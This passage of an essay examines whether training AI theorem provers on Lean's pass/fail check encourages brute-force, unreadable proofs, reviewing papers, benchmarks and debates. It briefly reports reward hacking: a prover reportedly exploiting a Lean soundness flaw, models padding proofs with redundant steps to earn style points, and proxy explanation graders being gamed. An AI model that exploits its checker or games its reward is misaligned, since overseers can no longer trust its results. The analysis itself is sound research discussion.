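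Penalizing computation instead of length prevents some of the bad cases. At Macbeth's suggestion, Gu and colleagues repeated the shortening but minimized Lean's own measure of computing effort. The slow proofs disappeared on miniF2F, and the average length still fell to 96 tokens, compared with 75 when they minimized length. The penalty discourages exhaustive searches, but not calls to fast automation. The one-word omega proof checks in half a second, so it would do well on either measure.

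### An explanation that costs 30 tokens

Another of the nine examples allows an exact calculation of what a length reward does to an explanation. The problem gives 3a + b + c = −3, a + 3b + c = 9 and a + b + 3c = 19, and asks for a proof that abc = −56. Goedel-Prover-V2's proof has 214 tokens, many of them unnecessary. A tidy version could keep its plan:

```lean
have hb : b = a + 6 := by linarith
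have hc : c = a + 11 := by linarith
have ha : a = -4 := by linarith
rw [hb, hc, ha]
norm_num
```

Subtracting the first equation from each of the others gives b and c in terms of a, and the first equation then gives a. This tidy version has 41 tokens and would earn a reward of (214 − 41)/214 = 0.81. ProofOptimizer's version has 11 tokens and earns 0.95. It states that a = −4 and leaves the rest to nlinarith, so a reader never learns the values of b and c. The reward rises both when the original is tidied, which improves the explanation, and when the tidy version is shortened to ProofOptimizer's, which removes most of the explanation.

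The same problem arises with the triangle inequality from 1983. A proof that stated the identity, checked it by algebra and showed that no term can be negative would explain the result and establish that equality holds only when a = b = c. It would be longer than the call to nlinarith, though, because it would have to include both the identity and the facts that make each term nonnegative. Length is a reasonable measure of clutter, but once the clutter is gone, further shortening tends to remove intermediate results, because a call to automation takes one token however much reasoning it replaces.

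### Training a prover on shortened proofs

Gu and colleagues also tested whether shorter proofs make better training data. They prepared two sets of proofs for the same problems: Goedel-Prover-V2's original proofs, which averaged 147 tokens, and versions shortened by ProofOptimizer, which averaged 85. They then fine-tuned their base model separately on each set and measured how many miniF2F problems each resulting model solved in 32 attempts.

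The model trained on shortened proofs did about 2% better than the one trained on the original proofs. If this means percentage points, the difference is about five problems out of 244. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, started higher on the original proofs but soon became nearly the same for both sets. Training on the original proofs also caused occasional spikes in the loss, perhaps because of a few extremely long proofs. Lowering the learning rate reduced the spikes without improving the scores, so the spikes probably don't explain the difference.

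The researchers call these experiments preliminary and give no margin of error, so repeating the training might produce a smaller gap or none. It is also unclear which feature of the shorter proofs led to the small gain. Removing redundant steps may have made the proofs easier to learn from, or the model may have learned to call strong automation sooner, which leaves fewer steps that can fail. Training a third model on proofs without redundant steps, but with their intermediate results intact, would help separate these explanations.

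### Adding style to a prover's reward

ProofOptimizer starts from a finished proof. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, instead added measures of style to the reward of a model that proves theorems from scratch. They started from Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B and trained it to write a proof, read Lean's error messages and revise. The basic reward depended mainly on whether Lean accepted the result. In three further runs, accepted proofs earned an additional term:

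- The tactic-count term depends on the number of tactics in the proof.
- The automation term is the average "power" of the tactics, taken from a table in which ring, simp and linarith rank as powerful.
- The progress term compares the number of open goals before and after a tactic. A tactic that reduces four goals to one scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, and one that doesn't reduce the number scores 0.

They then gave each model 32 attempts at each miniF2F problem. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 244:

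| Reward | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 63.1% | 154 |
| Correctness alone | 68.4% | 167 |
| With the tactic-count term | 69.2% | 169 |
| With the automation term | 68.0% | 166 |
| With the progress term | 67.2% | 164 |

Rewarding correctness alone produced nearly all of the improvement. The additional reward terms changed the result by one to three problems, too little to rank them. Ji and colleagues found no obvious benefit from the additional terms and kept the simple reward.

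The progress term shows how hard it is to score good steps automatically. A clever substitution scores 0 because it replaces one goal with another. Stating a useful intermediate result also scores 0 because it adds a goal. The routine tactic that finishes the proof receives the full score.

The tactic-count result is harder to interpret because the paper's text and formula are inconsistent. The text associates fewer tactics with more elegant reasoning, but the formula adds the number of tactics to the reward with a weight of +1. If a valid proof alone earns 1, a proof with three tactics would earn 4 and one with twenty would earn 21, which would encourage the model to pad its proofs. ProofOptimizer's results show which sign its researchers used, but Ji and colleagues report only how many problems each model solved, not how long its proofs were. The 69.2% could therefore come from rewarding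 either short proofs or long ones. The experiment also can't show whether any of the terms changed the style of the proofs.

### Rewarding structure or readability

*ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney et al., 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite proofs, mostly written by people. In separate runs, the goal was to use fewer tactics, name fewer library lemmas, or divide the proof into more self-contained parts, which the paper calls modularity. The model learned from pairs of its own rewrites in which one scored better than the other. It improved on all three measures, but only on a minority of theorems.

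The printed examples show how each measure can fail to serve its purpose. One proof about pairs of sets spelled out both directions of an equivalence. Minimizing tactics reduced it to a call to simp_all followed by one to aesop, a general search tactic. Ahuja and colleagues point out that naming fewer lemmas can also favor automation, since a tactic such as simp may use many library facts without naming them. Optimizing for modularity made a very short proof much longer. The theorem states that one system of logic is no stronger than another. The original proof applied a library lemma and used aesop to check that the first system's axioms are all axioms of the second. The rewritten proof states the lemma's conclusion for these two systems as one claim and the inclusion of the axioms as another, then combines them. A beginner might find this clearer, but the argument is the same. The researchers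 describe their measures as proxies and did not ask the people who maintain Lean libraries which versions they preferred.

Counting intermediate claims is an even cruder measure. The search in *IneqAgent* (2026), a system for proving inequalities, gives a candidate proof 0.05 points for each new line that begins with a word such as "have" or "lemma", up to 0.20. These points only guide the search. They would be easy to exploit as a training reward, because a model could earn them by restating known facts with `have`, as Reaper-1 does.

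Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proof-Refactor* that rewarding shorter proofs encourages compression at the expense of meaningful lemmas, so they avoid scoring proofs with a single formula. Their system uses general-purpose models, without additional training, to pick out parts of a proof, restate them as more general lemmas, prove those lemmas and rebuild the proof around them. A language model then graded the results for structure, quality of lemma statements, choice of tactics, reuse of the library and readability.

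On AxiomProver's twelve Putnam proofs, the system's average grade was 4.27, compared with 3.96 for a simpler method that also used a language model to reorganize the proofs. The simpler method removed 8.3% of the words and the system removed 4.5%, so the method that shortened the proofs more got the lower average grade. The grades are only a rough guide, because the grader and human reviewers chose the same winner on 75% of 28 problems.

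One of their examples comes closest to a real improvement in the argument. Problem B6 of the 1968 Putnam asks for a proof that, for any sequence K₀, K₁, K₂, … of compact sets of rational numbers, some compact set of rationals lies inside none of them. (Among the rationals, a set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set.) The idea is to choose, for each n, a rational number qₙ that is outside Kₙ and within 1/(n + 1) of 0. Together with 0, the numbers qₙ form a compact set that no Kₙ contains.

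The original Lean proof has 86 lines, most of which show from the definition that this last set is compact. The simpler method moved that passage into its own lemma, and the result had 84 lines. Proof-Refactor instead proved that the qₙ converge to 0 and cited a library theorem that a convergent sequence together with its limit is compact. This took 52 lines and lets a reader see why the set is compact. Here the shorter proof is also more insightful, because the system found the right general fact instead of a stronger tactic.

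A reward for readability would need a grader that is consistent and cheap enough to run thousands of times. In *ProofJudge*, Caldwell (2026) tested six language models as graders on 218 declarations from Mathlib. Each model separately scored an early version of each declaration that reviewers had sent back and the version they finally accepted. The best model scored the accepted version higher 80.8% of the time and the weakest 63.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. But each model reversed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts when a test was repeated. The scores also cover naming, conventions and use of the library, so they measure whether a proof belongs in Mathlib more than whether it explains anything. Caldwell suggests using such scores as a reward in reinforcement learning but leaves this to future work.

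*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a study of proofs written by language models, scores conciseness separately from avoidance of brute force. To judge conciseness, it uses a strong model to shorten each proof as far as possible, because some theorems need longer proofs than others. The other score measures how well a proof avoids heavy algebra, enumeration and case checking. Under such a scheme, a one-line call to nlinarith could get full marks for conciseness but poor marks for avoiding calculation.

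## Brute force in proofs written in ordinary language

The provers in the earlier cases all wrote Lean. The brute force in their proofs could come from Lean, from a reward that doesn't depend on style, or from habits language models have anyway. Proofs in ordinary language help separate these causes because they don't have to compile. If models calculate just as much in these proofs, Lean can't be the only cause.

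### ProofRank

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* presents ProofRank, a benchmark of 382 hard competition problems in algebra, geometry, combinatorics, number theory and calculus. Each problem has a known final answer, but models must also justify their answers in full. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, checks the final answer and then checks whether each step follows. Its verdicts were right on 93.5% of 200 sampled solutions.

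ProofRank has five measures:

- **Conciseness:** The score compares a proof's length with that of its shortened version. If 700 words shrink to 200, the proof was 3.5 times as long as necessary.
- **Computational ease:** GPT-OSS-120B reads two proofs of the same problem and picks the one with less calculation.
- **Cognitive simplicity:** The same judge picks the proof that is easier to follow.
- **Diversity:** Each model solves a problem four times, and the judge groups the solutions by technique. The score is the entropy of the groups, which is 0 if every solution uses the same technique and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 if all four differ.
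- **Adaptivity:** The model must solve a problem with a requested technique. There are 445 such requests.

Computational ease is the closest of these to the opposite of brute force. ProofRank turns the judge's choices into ratings with an average of 1200. Apart from a correction for the order in which the judge sees the proofs, the chance that model a's proof wins against model b's is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(rₐ − r_b)/400)),

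where rₐ and r_b are their ratings.

| Model | Computational ease | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1636 | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 1609 | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1566 | 86.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1414 | 29.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1260 | 29.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5-Think | 1215 | 53.5% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 1151 | 34.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1064 | 41.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 1027 | 60.7% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 990 | 31.4% |
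| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 988 | 47.9% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 852 | 71.2% |
| GLM-5 | 829 | 49.1% |

By the formula, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's proof should win 88% of comparisons with GLM-5's. The three most accurate models also calculate the least, but the pattern does not hold for the other ten. Qwen3.5-397B solves the fewest problems but ranks fourth in computational ease, while Gemini-3.7-Flash solves 71% and ranks second to last. Across all thirteen models, the rank correlation between computational ease and accuracy is about 0.25. The correlations of conciseness, cognitive simplicity and diversity with accuracy are also between 0.2 and 0.4. Only adaptivity correlates strongly with accuracy, at 0.89, partly because only correct attempts count toward it.

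The best problem solvers don't calculate the most, which suggests that training for correctness may not push strongly toward calculation. However, the ratings don't measure how much these solvers would have calculated with different training.

ProofRank compares two models on a problem only when both have solved it. Without that rule, Step-3.5-Flash gained 326 points for computational ease and GPT-5.6-Sol lost 376, because wrong solutions often contain high-level claims but omit the hard part. A training reward for style would have the same weakness unless it applied only to correct proofs.

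### Coordinates without Lean

The researchers also collected human solutions and grouped them with the models' solutions by technique. On average, 24% of a model's correct solutions used a technique found in no human solution. Many of these were in geometry, where the models often used Cartesian coordinates, complex numbers or trigonometry. For GPT-5.4, 47.3% of geometry solutions used a technique that matched no human solution. The researchers attribute Qwen3.5-397B's high rating largely to its more elegant ideas, such as avoiding the heavy calculation that most other models use in geometry.

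So models prefer coordinates even when no Lean tactic does the algebra and no missing lemma prevents a classical proof. The human solutions are a slightly unfair standard, though, because people chose which ones to publish, and a contestant who worked through two pages of coordinates is less likely to post the result. The collection is also incomplete, and 31% of the human solutions had no match among the models' solutions either.

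### What it costs to ask for another style

The researchers then added instructions about style to the prompt and reran eleven of the models. These are the median changes:

| Instruction | Change in the relevant rating | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate less | +250 | −2.3 |
| Calculate more | −181 | +0.5 |
| Make the proof easier to follow | +66 | −1.8 |
| Make the proof harder to follow | −262 | −1.1 |
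| Be more concise | +634 | −5.5 |
| Be much more concise | +1,114 | −10.9 |

A gain of 250 points means that a model's proof with less calculation would win about 65% of comparisons with its usual one. How much a model calculates is therefore partly a default that a user can change. Asking for brevity lowers accuracy more because models start to skip necessary steps. The drop in accuracy also varies widely, and each of the six instructions lowered at least one model's accuracy by more than 10 points.

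The first two rows give a rough estimate of p_A/p_B, the ratio of acceptance rates in the two-style model. The median of the eleven models solves 53.5% of the problems by default. Adding 0.5 percentage points for more calculation gives 54.0%, and subtracting 2.3 for less gives 51.2%, so the ratio is about 1.05. At that ratio, brute force would spread only slowly.

The gap in Lean looks much larger. Without its algebra tools, Shen and colleagues' geometry prover proved only about a quarter as many statements. This suggests that algebra's advantage in Lean comes more from the difficulty of formalizing insightful arguments than from the difficulty of finding them. However, the two experiments used different problems. Telling a model to calculate less also only partly changes its style, so the true ratio in ordinary language may be well above 1.05.

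### Can a language model judge style?

These results all depend on GPT-OSS-120B's judgments. To test them, three of the researchers and an outside annotator with olympiad experience compared pairs of proofs themselves. Two people scored 100% for agreeing on a pair, 0% for choosing opposite proofs, and 50% if only one of them had a preference. Their agreement averaged 84.8% on computational ease and 80.7% on cognitive simplicity. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the researchers averaged 82.1% and 85.3%, so it agreed with people about as much as they agreed with each other.

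Conciseness was harder to judge, with only 58.2% agreement, because different proofs are wordy in different places. ProofRank therefore measures how much a proof can be shortened instead of asking a judge. Counting words would have been worse, since the shorter proof matched the annotators' choice only 42.3% of the time.

The annotators also chose the more insightful and the more elegant proof in each pair, although neither quality counts toward the ratings. They agreed 85.1% of the time on insight and 83.0% on elegance. Like the mathematicians studied by Mejía Ramos and colleagues, they compared proofs fairly consistently on qualities that are hard to define. Their choices for computational ease and elegance correlated at 0.51, so they tended to find proofs with less calculation more elegant, though there were many exceptions.

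The outside annotator judged only 22 pairs for each quality, so this is a weak check on the researchers' own taste. GPT-OSS-120B also rates itself, though it gave itself a below-average score for computational ease.

### Other rewards that ignore style

ProofRank can't show how much of the calculation is due to training with Lean. The companies behind most of these models disclose little about how they were trained. Some may have used Lean rewards, and a habit learned in Lean could carry over into prose. The benchmark also doesn't include versions of the models from before reinforcement learning.

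Training a model without Lean wouldn't settle the matter either. Developers often train models on problems with known answers and reward any solution that reaches the right one. This reward ignores style, just as Lean's proof check does.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained models on grade-school math problems. When they rewarded the models only for correct answers, the written solutions became harder for people to check in limited time. To fix this, they trained a small model to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They rewarded one version of the larger model for correct solutions that the small model accepted, and another for incorrect solutions that it accepted. As this training went on, people became better at checking the first version's solutions.

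The experiment measured how easily people could check a solution, not how much insight it contained. A long calculation can be easier to check line by line than a clever argument. But the result does show that training can change how models write even when the reward doesn't score the writing and no proof assistant is involved.

More recent work suggests that the problem has spread beyond mathematics. Thomas Hikaru Clark, Matias Martin and Kyle Mahowald found that models' prose relies more than human prose on grammatical constructions known to slow readers down (reported in Physics arXiv Blog, 2026, *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*). They blame training that increasingly focuses on mathematics, code and reasoning, where dense text is an advantage.

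### Euclid's theorems proved again

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models write prose proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, in order. For each proposition, they gave the model only the statement and the definitions, postulates, common notions and earlier propositions it was allowed to cite, and required it to list everything it used. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 three times and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each, then compared the lists with the citations in Thomas Heath's English translation.

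The paper measures the similarity of two proofs by dividing the number of citations they share by the number that appear in either. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. Pairs of Opus runs averaged about 0.68, while an Opus run and Heath's text averaged about 0.37. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Heath's. The models also tended to cite earlier, more basic propositions where Euclid cites a later one that covers more of the argument. The paper calls this "building from the ground up".

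The pattern resembles a complaint about Lean proofs, that agents use low-level steps when a library theorem would do. But much of it reflects explicitness rather than brute force. In the Opus runs, 68% of the proofs followed Euclid's argument and differed only in how detailed their citations were, while 27% took a different route. Euclid's proofs also never cite many of the definitions he lists, whereas the models were told to record everything they used. Li and colleagues found that the pattern persisted when the prompt changed. They had only one human text, though, so their figures don't show how much two human authors would differ.

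The models also differed. GPT-6 Astra took a different route from Euclid in 35% of its proofs and Fable 5.1 in only 7%, so their arguments can still vary considerably despite whatever they share.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Competition problems and Euclid are familiar material, but the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 are a test on research mathematics. They are in ordinary language, and more than half have no Lean code. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main result. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI therefore published results that Lean had not checked, although Lean may still have been used in training the model.

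Many readers disliked the papers. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the proofs "dense" and "unreadable" and describe the release as industrial pollution of mathematics. The two computer scientists had argued in 1979, with Alan Perlis, that a theorem gains acceptance only as people read, criticize and reuse its proof.

The paper on the Unique Games Conjecture drew especially detailed complaints. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is intractable. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for many years, called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help" in messages that her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She also complained that its citations were often irrelevant and that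 it relied on earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't rule this out. She asked another model what one central construction was supposed to achieve, and it pieced the answer together from all over the paper.

Yet Moshkovitz also reported that the proof uses a "completely new bizarre code", built recursively. A code here is a way of writing an answer as a long string so that a few spot checks reveal errors. She thought that a more natural code might also work, and that people had a lot to learn from the paper. An argument that depends on such a new construction is the opposite of brute force, even if it is badly written.

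### Poor writing or a poor argument?

Rewriting a proof without changing its argument can show whether the writing or the argument made it hard to follow. If the new version is still pages of unexplained calculation, the problem is the argument.

Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games paper and got one, according to Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post by his co-blogger Bill Gasarch. Gasarch wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on the same blog, Fortnow adds that Claude may be worse than OpenAI's model at proving theorems but is better at writing them up.

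This is one paper, and Fortnow doesn't report a test of how well readers understood the new version. But he also points out that early human proofs are often badly written. As a student in 1985, he spent many hours checking a manuscript by Johan Håstad on the switching lemma, a result about simple circuits. When his advisor asked for the intuition instead of the details, he had none. He only really understood the lemma years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it. In that case the understanding came from a new argument, so tidier prose would not have been enough.

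Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that OpenAI's proofs may have equivalent versions that people would find easier to understand. He proposes looking for them by size, measured relative to a shared library. For example, a proof that derives the same fact in six places would shrink if it stated the fact once as a lemma. He grants that size may not be the only criterion, and ProofOptimizer's results support this, because replacing an explanation with a call to automation also makes a proof smaller.

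In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured this kind of reuse in 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects, using the full proofs that Lean checks after the tactics have run. He calculated how much shorter each proof could be if it proved every repeated piece only once, and how much of that saving the proof achieved. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible saving, compared with 73% for Mathlib's. Among proofs that used no automation, the figures were 55% for OpenAI and 86% for Mathlib.

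OpenAI's proofs also stated many unnecessary intermediate claims. Removing these claims would make 40% of the proofs smaller, compared with 13% in Mathlib. Reaper-1 similarly sometimes used `have` only to restate known facts. However, Aryal found that OpenAI's proofs were longer mostly because they called more automation. Excluding automation, they were no more compressible than Mathlib's.

We would expect more automation and less reuse if Lean's check favored any proof that compiles. But Mathlib is a demanding standard, since reviewers polish its proofs so that others can build on them. The code may also reflect the translation into Lean more than the argument in the manuscript. A model could have a good idea, write it up in prose, and then use automation to produce a proof of each step that Lean accepts.

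Other manuscripts also show signs of ideas. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers. The problem is whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. For whole numbers, the answer has been known since 1970 to be no. People had tried to extend this result to fractions by finding a suitable formula that defines the whole numbers within them, but nobody could. The model's proof does not use such a definition.

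Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, searched 38 of the 372 groups of papers, one group for each problem, for lemmas, constructions and proof methods that others might reuse. The catalogue does not certify that these are correct or new, and a search for ideas will pass over papers that lack them. Nobody seems to have taken a random sample of the manuscripts and classified the arguments. A study could have a single model rewrite every paper in the sample, so that differences in writing mattered less, and then have experts compare the amount of calculation with that in human papers on similar problems.

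### Are the results mostly counterexamples?

One easier test is whether counterexamples dominate AI's results, as they might if it succeeded mainly by brute force. A single counterexample disproves a conjecture that something holds in every case, and a computer can sometimes find one by searching and confirm it by calculation.

Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's release, or 21%. The most famous result since then is a proof of a general statement, not a counterexample. djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. The hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line.

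OpenAI's model was therefore not mostly finding counterexamples. But the share of counterexamples is a poor measure of brute force, because a counterexample can require a deep construction and a general theorem can be proved almost entirely by checking cases.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained one model with a Lean reward and an identical model with a language-model grader, then compared the style of their proofs. Such an experiment would address the question more directly than comparing finished models.

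Both copies of the model would need to write their proofs in prose, because the difference between Lean code and English would otherwise hide any difference in the arguments. For the first copy, a fixed system would translate each proof into Lean and give a reward if Lean accepted the translation. For the second, a grader would read the proof and reward it if every step seemed correct. A third copy, rewarded only for the right final answer, would show how much of any change comes from pass/fail rewards in general. If checking proofs with Lean encourages brute force, the first copy should shift further toward calculation than the other two.

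ProofRank's pairwise judge could compare the two models' proofs of problems that both solve, with the starting model as a baseline. With 300 such problems, a 50–50 split would have a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If the Lean-trained model's proof were more calculation-heavy in 60% of the pairs, the difference would probably not be due to chance, but the training would have to be repeated to rule out an accident of one run.

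The grader would have its own biases. It might accept a smooth argument with a gap in it, and the model would then learn to write more arguments like it. Its proofs could then seem more elegant, as Step-3.5-Flash's wrong solutions did, so the researchers would have to check the proofs independently before comparing their style.

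## Is any sound proof good enough for training?

The choice of reward would matter much less if a model could learn equally well from any proof that Lean accepts. In 2025 a Lean user raised a similar question on the community's forum, after GPT-5 had finished a proof by making small changes until Lean stopped reporting errors. The user wondered whether it mattered how a proof was found, as long as it compiled. Ruben Van de Velde replied that it depends on the goal. Such a proof is enough to pass Lean's check, he wrote, but maybe not so useful to someone who wants to learn (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

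The case for rewarding correctness alone rests on five premises:

1. Nobody can talk Lean into accepting a false step, so the reward is reliable.
2. A reward for taste would be subjective, and models would learn to game it.
3. Brute force solves problems, and those solutions make further training possible.
4. Harder problems will defeat brute force and push models toward better ideas.
5. People or models can simplify a finished proof later.

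If all five premises hold, penalizing ugly proofs would only slow training, since harder problems and later editing would lead to elegant proofs anyway. Each premise has defenders, but someone can defend one without accepting the whole argument.

### Lean can't be persuaded

A confident tone can sway a human grader or a language model, but not Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a 2026 thesis, describes formal verification as a source of "unusually clean correctness signals". In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026) writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and reliability. He has good reason to care about checking, since the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, his best-known result, took about 20 work-years.

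The usual objection is that Lean has bugs. In another forum thread from the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), the user GasStationManager warned that reinforcement learning gives provers an incentive to break the proof checker, and that nobody would be notified if one succeeded. Jason Rute called this a fair worry. It has some basis, because *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites a report that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B exploited a flaw in one version of Lean. In July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that could have let a false theorem through.

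Developers can reduce this risk by checking proofs with a second, independently written program. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes an account of the July bug, which someone had used, with AI assistance, to "disprove" a famous conjecture. The supposed disproof also passed an outdated version of an independent checker, but only because that version had an unrelated bug, which the developers had already fixed.

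Getting the formal statement right can also be hard. Xena gives the example of Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Just stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully.

These problems are reasons to check statements and maintain the checker, but not to reward style, because a grader for elegance would be easier to exploit than Lean.

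### A reward for taste would be easy to game

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) calls exposition a much "fuzzier" target than verification and warns that one can over-optimize it. In a human-written paper, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows readers where the difficulty lies. A text that makes every step look equally easy is pleasant to read but hard to learn from, and a readability grader might well score it higher.

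In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Najib Idrissi (2026) doubts that all proofs can be ranked on a single scale from good to bad, because a long, ugly proof and a short, conceptual one can accomplish different things.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows the damage gaming can do outside mathematics. It studied models that apply written policies and explain their decisions. The policies were computer code, so the researchers could calculate exactly whether an explanation gave the real reason for a decision. An approximate measure of explanation quality, which was easier to compute, reversed the correct choice in about 21% of selections. In every replication, models trained on the approximate measure ended up with lower true rewards than models trained on the exact one, and the difference was significant in most of them. No exact measure of insight exists for proofs, so this kind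 of damage would be hard to detect there.

Correctness can be over-optimized too. Tao applies Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Solving problems used to go along with developing techniques, training students and building theories, so mathematicians could use it as a stand-in for all of these. He expects that they will no longer go together under heavy optimization for solved problems. Rewarding only correctness avoids arguments about taste because it gives taste no weight.

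A developer can avoid rewarding elegant but invalid proofs by scoring style only after Lean has accepted the proof. This addresses the objection that over-optimizing for taste is worse than over-optimizing for correctness, which leads to ugly but valid proofs. The worst outcome is then a valid proof with a misleading explanation, so the risk of gaming is a better argument for keeping Lean's check than for ignoring style.

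### Brute force makes further training possible

Reinforcement learning needs problems that a model solves some of the time. For Leanabell-Prover-V2, Ji and colleagues selected statements with pass rates between 1/8 and 1/2. If a model solves a problem by brute force once in eight attempts and never by insight, the problem is usable only because of the brute-force proof.

A proved theorem is also useful whatever its proof looks like, because later proofs can cite it, as Hales notes about the theorems in Mathlib. A system that collects its own theorems could build on brute-force results in the same way.

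But a model trained on a proof learns the proof's method as well as the fact that the theorem is true. Even verified code can be badly written, as *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues in response to people who assume that formal code is free of slop. Tao adds that AI's success in mathematics depends on training on theories that people spent centuries rebuilding and simplifying. Provers that learn mostly from their own unedited proofs would be training on material that nobody has reworked in this way.

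A narrow method may also fail when the problem changes slightly, as the inequality provers' methods did when researchers duplicated a problem with new variables. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (Gyevnár and DeDeo, 2026) cites another case where a prover could succeed almost every time on one wording of a theorem but mostly fail on an equivalent one.

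Early success can also remove a problem from training before the model finds a better proof. In the earlier two-style example, Lean's acceptance rate passes 50% after two rounds. If a developer reapplied a filter like Ji and colleagues' before each round, it would drop the problem at that point. By then 90% of the attempts would use brute force, and the model would get no more practice at the insightful proof. But dropping the problem would at least stop it from reinforcing brute force any further.

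Proofs may not need to be elegant to be useful for training. The one direct comparison found that training on proofs a model had shortened gave a gain of only about 2%, and shortening a proof doesn't reliably make it more insightful. Developers can also add a theorem proved by brute force to a library that the prover may cite, while leaving its proof out of the training data. This keeps most of the benefit of brute force without teaching the model to imitate it.

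### Harder problems will force better ideas

This premise has held up well for human mathematicians. The number theorist Peter Scholze has said that he cares most about definitions, but that nobody finds the right ones by pure thought, and that mathematicians have to find problems that can't be solved without a new concept. David Bessis quotes this remark in *The fall of the theorem economy* and offers his own career as an example. He became known for proving a classical conjecture about reflection groups, but he thinks his real achievement was inventing the definition that made the proof possible.

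Bessis calls solving a big conjecture "a cryptographic proof" of conceptual innovation, but he believes that AI has made this no longer true. The pieces of a solution to many open problems may already be scattered across the literature. A mathematician reads a few hundred papers in a career, less than 0.1% of the total by his estimate, whereas a language model can train on the whole literature. It might therefore solve a hard problem without a new concept.

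Large calculations can have the same effect. An elliptic curve is given by a cubic equation, and its rank is the number of independent rational points needed to generate its infinite supply of them. Curves of very high rank are hard to find, and the difficulty grows with the rank. According to Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Scholze noted that a curve of rank 29, found by Elkies and Klagsbrun, came with a geometric explanation, while newer ones of rank 30 and 31 came only with equations. "We didn't *learn* anything really", he said.

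The sampling problem from the two-style model applies here too, since training can't reinforce an insightful approach that the model almost never tries.

On the other hand, combining known results can take a lot of insight. Bessis discovered that his most original idea was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant field, and he still regards that moment as the high point of his career. Provers have also produced good ideas on hard problems. AxiomProver used projections in the Putnam problem about commuting matrices and did better on it than the company's mathematicians. Matt Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, expects AI will soon be at least as creative as the most creative mathematicians alive.

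So hard problems can lead models to good ideas, but difficulty alone doesn't guarantee it. It depends on whether the model can solve the problem with the shortcuts available to it, and these increase with its training data, tactics and computing budget.

### Someone can simplify the proof later

theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes a prediction that people will eventually write up OpenAI's results in a readable and enlightening way, though it will take time. Formal proofs can certainly shrink. Hales reports that the company Math, Inc. produced about 500,000 lines of Lean for the sphere-packing theorem in 24 dimensions, and that pruning later reduced this to about 200,000.

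Yet cutting the proof by 60% did not make it useful to other people. Bessis describes the 200,000 lines as an orphan, with no clear definitions or general lemmas that others could build on. The team formalizing the 8-dimensional theorem had a similar experience with Math, Inc.'s code. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that cleaning it up was more trouble than it was worth, so the team threw it away and did the work properly, still with plenty of help from AI.

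A bad proof can also delay a good one. Bessis argues that once a company has announced the first formal proof of a famous theorem, nobody gets much credit for tidying it.

Shortening a proof also can't recover an insight that the proof doesn't contain. The remainder proof that 6 divides n³ − n is already a single tactic, and shortening it further would never produce a binomial coefficient. Idrissi makes the same point about research. If an AI answered one of his questions with a huge case-by-case proof that "should" have been a structural argument, he would know the answer but wouldn't consider the work done.

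However, a rewriter doesn't have to start from the old proof. Someone who knows that a theorem is true doesn't need to spend time looking for a counterexample, and can try any method of proving it. This is the best version of the premise, but it means that someone has to find a second proof "later", and the first one may help only by confirming that a proof exists.

### Settling theorems and improving ordinary reasoning

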